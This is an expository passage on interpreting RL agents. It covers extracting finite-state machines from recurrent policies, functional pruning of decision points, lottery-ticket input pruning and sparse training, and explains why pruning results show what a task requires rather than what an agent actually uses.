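A recurrent agent's memory is a list of continuously varying numbers, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted such agents into *Moore machines* in five steps. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation symbol.

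1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and its processed observations.
2. Train two small networks, one for memory and one for observations. Each compresses its input into a string of units that can only be −1, 0 or +1, then reconstructs the input from the string.
3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the strings. If the agent plays worse, fine-tune it to match the original's action distribution.
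4. Run the altered agent. Treat each distinct memory string as a state and each distinct observation string as a symbol, and record which states follow which.
5. Merge states that have the same action and lead to equivalent states. Also merge symbols that always have the same effect.

If $\delta(h,o)$ is the state that follows state $h$ and symbol $o$, the finished machine makes two kinds of disuse easy to recognise:

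$$\text{memory unused: } \delta(h,o) = \delta(h',o), \qquad \text{input unused: } \delta(h,o) = \delta(h,o'),$$

for all states $h, h'$ and all symbols $o, o'$.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on tasks with known answers. The environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current mode. In "Amnesia", the current observation determines the right action. The extracted machine had four states and four symbols, and each symbol led to the same state whatever had come before, so the machine doesn't use memory. In "Blind", the observations are useless, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps. That machine had ten states and only one symbol, so nothing the agent sees can affect its actions. A third task needed both memory and observations. Across the three tasks, 11 of the 12 extractions recovered the smallest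 correct machine.

The same patterns appeared in Atari games. The machine for a perfect Pong agent had as few as 3 states and 10 symbols, and it didn't use memory. The machines for Freeway and Bowling each had a single symbol. The Freeway agent always pressed "up", and the Bowling agent played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop of actions, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

These conclusions are about the machines, which don't always match the original agents. The Breakout agent scored 773, while its machines scored between 25 and 85 before fine-tuning and the best one scored 423 afterward. One reason for the gap was that the machine didn't press the fire button after clearing the first board, which rarely happened in the recordings. The conversion can therefore lose information that an agent uses only occasionally.

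Missing data also weakens the Pong result. Before merging, one machine had 380 states and 374 symbols, so its table had 142,120 entries, and recorded play could fill only a small fraction of them. The merging method is designed for incomplete tables and can give a missing entry any value that allows a merge. If a symbol appeared after only one state, the recordings can't show whether the same symbol after a different state would have led to a different action.

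### Functional pruning

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines hard to interpret, because one state often covered very different moments in a game. They went back to the machines before merging and looked for *decision points*, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. To find out which of these choices the machine needs, they used *functional pruning*:

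1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch at each decision point.
2. Remove the rarest branch at a decision point. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send the machine down that point's most frequent branch instead.
3. Run the machine again. If its score drops by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch.
4. Try the next rarest branch, and continue through all the decision points.

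A machine with no decision points left is *open-loop*, meaning it plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
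| Cart-pole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

Pruning made the machines for all seven Atari games open-loop without lowering their scores. Their memory only needs to track the agent's place in a fixed sequence of actions. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with much stronger agents trained by another algorithm, including one that scored about 390,000 in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the first agent.

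In the cart-pole control task, by contrast, the machine kept two decision points, where it switches between pushing left and right mainly according to the pole's angular velocity and angle. In Lunar Lander, also a control task, the machine needed nearly all of its decision points. Both tasks involve chance, so a fixed script would often fail, whereas in the versions of the Atari games used, the same actions always produce the same game.

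Danesh and colleagues stress that functional pruning can change what the agent does, because the branch it removes and the branch it keeps may contain different actions. In Pong, the ball's starting position differed very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the machine used this difference to choose between several sequences of moves. Each sequence won the point, so removing the choice didn't lower the score. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks one of two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature determines the route, even though the driver could always take the same one. The Pong machine likewise uses its observations, even though its score doesn't depend on them. An unchanged return is therefore a weak test of whether an agent uses an input, as the example of the two buttons that open the same door also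 showed.

The Pong machine could do without memory in the 2018 study and without observations in the 2021 study. Both results can be right because, in a game without chance, either the current image or the number of steps so far is enough to determine a good next move. The image and the step count are redundant, like units a and b in the toy agent, and neither result shows which of them the original network relied on.

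An experimenter could test how much the original network depends on its memory and on its observations by replacing each separately with values from other moments in the game and comparing the action distributions. The experimenter could also start the game after a random delay, so that the image and the step count no longer agree.

The Boxing agent's machine had no decision points even before pruning, but this shows little about how the agent uses its inputs. The machine had 1,097 states and 1,095 symbols. Almost every step had its own image, so the recordings didn't show what the agent would have done if it had seen a different one.

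When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes produced mostly separate sets of states, and the method revealed little. They suggest that the method may be inadequate, or that the networks store many separate scripts and match new observations to the closest one.

### Pruning a model that plays differently

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, apply a similar procedure to decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. They record a trained network's choices, fit a tree to them, and remove the least-visited nodes in batches. If the score falls too far, they split the batch in half and test each half, which isolates the nodes that matter. They also limit the total drop in score so that many small drops don't add up. They need these checks because some rarely visited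 nodes are crucial.

Even before pruning, though, some of the trees performed very differently from the networks they came from. In a task with a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023. In Lunar Lander, the tree did better, scoring 233 to the network's 149. So even if the tree can do without a branch that checks the lander's speed, the network may still use the speed.

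An extracted model is more informative when it closely matches the agent's choices. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits finite-state machines to reproduce a recurrent policy's decisions as closely as possible on sampled episodes. Even a perfect match on those episodes would not show what the policy does in other episodes.

### Which inputs are enough to learn a task?

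Retraining after pruning shows what a task requires. *PoPS* (2020), an early example, prunes a network under the guidance of a trained one, uses the result to estimate how large a network the task needs, and trains a new network of that size. It repeats these steps until it finds no more redundancy.

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to find out which inputs are enough to learn a task. A *lottery ticket* is a small part of a network that can learn a task about as well as the whole. To find one, they trained an agent, deleted the 20% of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their initial values, and trained again. After ten rounds, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the weights remain. If an input loses all its connections, the agent has to learn without it in later rounds.

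| Task | Inputs that were enough |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 of 4: the pole's angle and angular velocity |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link pendulum) | 2 of 6: the angular velocities of the two links |
| Walker2D (a simulated walking robot) | 11 of 22 |
| Ant (a simulated four-legged robot) | 22 of 28 |

In a maze game with 1,200 inputs, pruning removed the inputs that would show an enemy in places enemies can't reach. In a simplified Space Invaders, the agent kept only the inputs that show bullets one step away from hitting it. Vischer and colleagues also trained ordinary dense networks on only the inputs that remained after pruning. In the maze game, these networks learned as fast as networks that received all the inputs, which is good evidence that the removed inputs weren't needed.

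The fact that agents can learn to succeed without the pruned inputs is not evidence that the original agents ignored them. In cart-pole, Vischer and colleagues explain that the laws of motion are the same regardless of the cart's position and speed. But in the standard version of the task, the episode also ends if the cart runs off the track. An agent that can see the cart's position might well use it to stay near the middle, even though other agents learn to succeed without it.

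In Acrobot, Vischer and colleagues' agents could learn the task from the two angular velocities alone. But at one of the two decision points in Danesh and colleagues' Acrobot machine, the most influential inputs were the second link's velocity and the sine of the first link's angle. Although this machine came from a different agent, and Danesh and colleagues measured influence with gradients rather than ablation, the result suggests that an agent can use an input it could have learned to do without.

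The choice of starting weights also affects which inputs survive. One common rule draws the starting weights of a layer with $n$ inputs at random with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.71 for 4 inputs, 0.18 for 64 and 0.04 for 1,200. Because the procedure deletes the smallest weights anywhere in the network, it tends to remove few weights from the first layer in cart-pole and many in the maze game. In the small control tasks, Vischer and colleagues had to divide the first layer's starting weights by ten to identify the unneeded inputs reliably. This bias affects how much of the layer is pruned, but it can't explain why some inputs in that layer lose all their connections while others keep theirs.

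*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports a similar result for memory. Its agents solved memory tasks even when their recurrent layers kept their random starting weights and only the other layers learned. So an agent doesn't need to learn how to store information to solve these tasks. But if an agent's recurrent layer was trained, replacing it with a random one may still ruin the agent's performance, because the other layers have adapted to the trained one.

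### What very sparse agents do and don't show

A network's *sparsity* is the share of its weights that are zero. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of training sparse agents and found that 80% to 90% of the weights could usually be zero with little loss of performance. The results varied by task, and in the Atari game Q*bert none of the sparse agents matched the dense one.

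Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, 2024) tripled the width of the convolutional layers and gradually deleted the smallest weights during training. Sparsities of 90% and 95% raised scores across 15 Atari games by 33%, and 99% sparsity maintained them. Tripling the width of two neighbouring layers gives nine times as many weights between them, so at 95% sparsity there are still 45% as many as between layers of normal width.

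It is tempting to conclude that a dense agent ignores 95% of its weights, but the experiment didn't test this, because the sparse agent kept learning as it lost weights. Pruning started a fifth of the way through training and ended four-fifths of the way through. Between those points, the sparsity was

$$s = 0.95\,\big(1 - (1-u)^3\big),$$

where $u$ rises from 0 to 1. Halfway through training, 83% of the weights were already gone, and the others had the second half to take over their work.

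Suppose an extended version of the toy agent has ten units that all indicate the goal's side as +1 or −1, each with a weight of 0.4. Together they give log-odds of 4 or −4, so the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.982. If someone deletes nine of the units and retrains the agent, the remaining unit can learn a weight of 4, and the new agent performs just as well with 90% fewer weights. Deleting the same nine units without retraining leaves log-odds of only 0.4 or −0.4 and lowers the probability to 0.599, because the original agent used all ten.

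Sparse agents can outperform dense ones for reasons unrelated to unused weights. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted weights at random before training, when no weight had learned anything. This raised returns by up to 40% on difficult simulated movement tasks in networks of about 109 million weights, but high sparsity lowered returns in networks of about 4.5 million.

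Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier training. As the large dense networks trained, many units in the critic became inactive, the learning signal faded, and updates from different examples interfered with each other. These problems were much milder in the sparse networks. Resetting the network during training greatly helped the large dense agents but did not help the sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse agents had not lost their ability to learn.

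Vischer and colleagues trained some networks by reinforcement learning and others to imitate an expert. The imitators could lose more of their weights before their performance fell. This also suggests that some weights matter mainly for learning, since discovering a good policy by trial and error seems to take more weights than carrying it out.

How sparse an agent can be also depends on which weights the method removes. *RNM-TD3* (2026) divides each row of weights into small groups and allows only a few nonzero weights in each, a pattern that some chips can process faster. With half of the weights removed, a simulated ant scored 14% more than the dense agent. With 87.5% removed, a simulated humanoid scored only 28% as much as the dense agent, while another method, which didn't require a regular pattern, reached 102% at the same target sparsity. The humanoid task doesn't require a fixed share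 of weights, so a sparsity figure can't show how many weights a dense agent uses.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that many random subsets of a language model's weights are each enough for reinforcement learning, as long as they aren't too small. A weight outside one of these subsets may belong to another, so its absence from a successful sparse network is weak evidence that the full model doesn't use it.

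To test whether a dense agent does not use 95% of its weights, an experimenter would have to delete those weights, leave the others unchanged, and compare the agent's action distributions before and after. Norton's keep-only test on agents with frozen filters did this with units instead of weights, but compared only scores.
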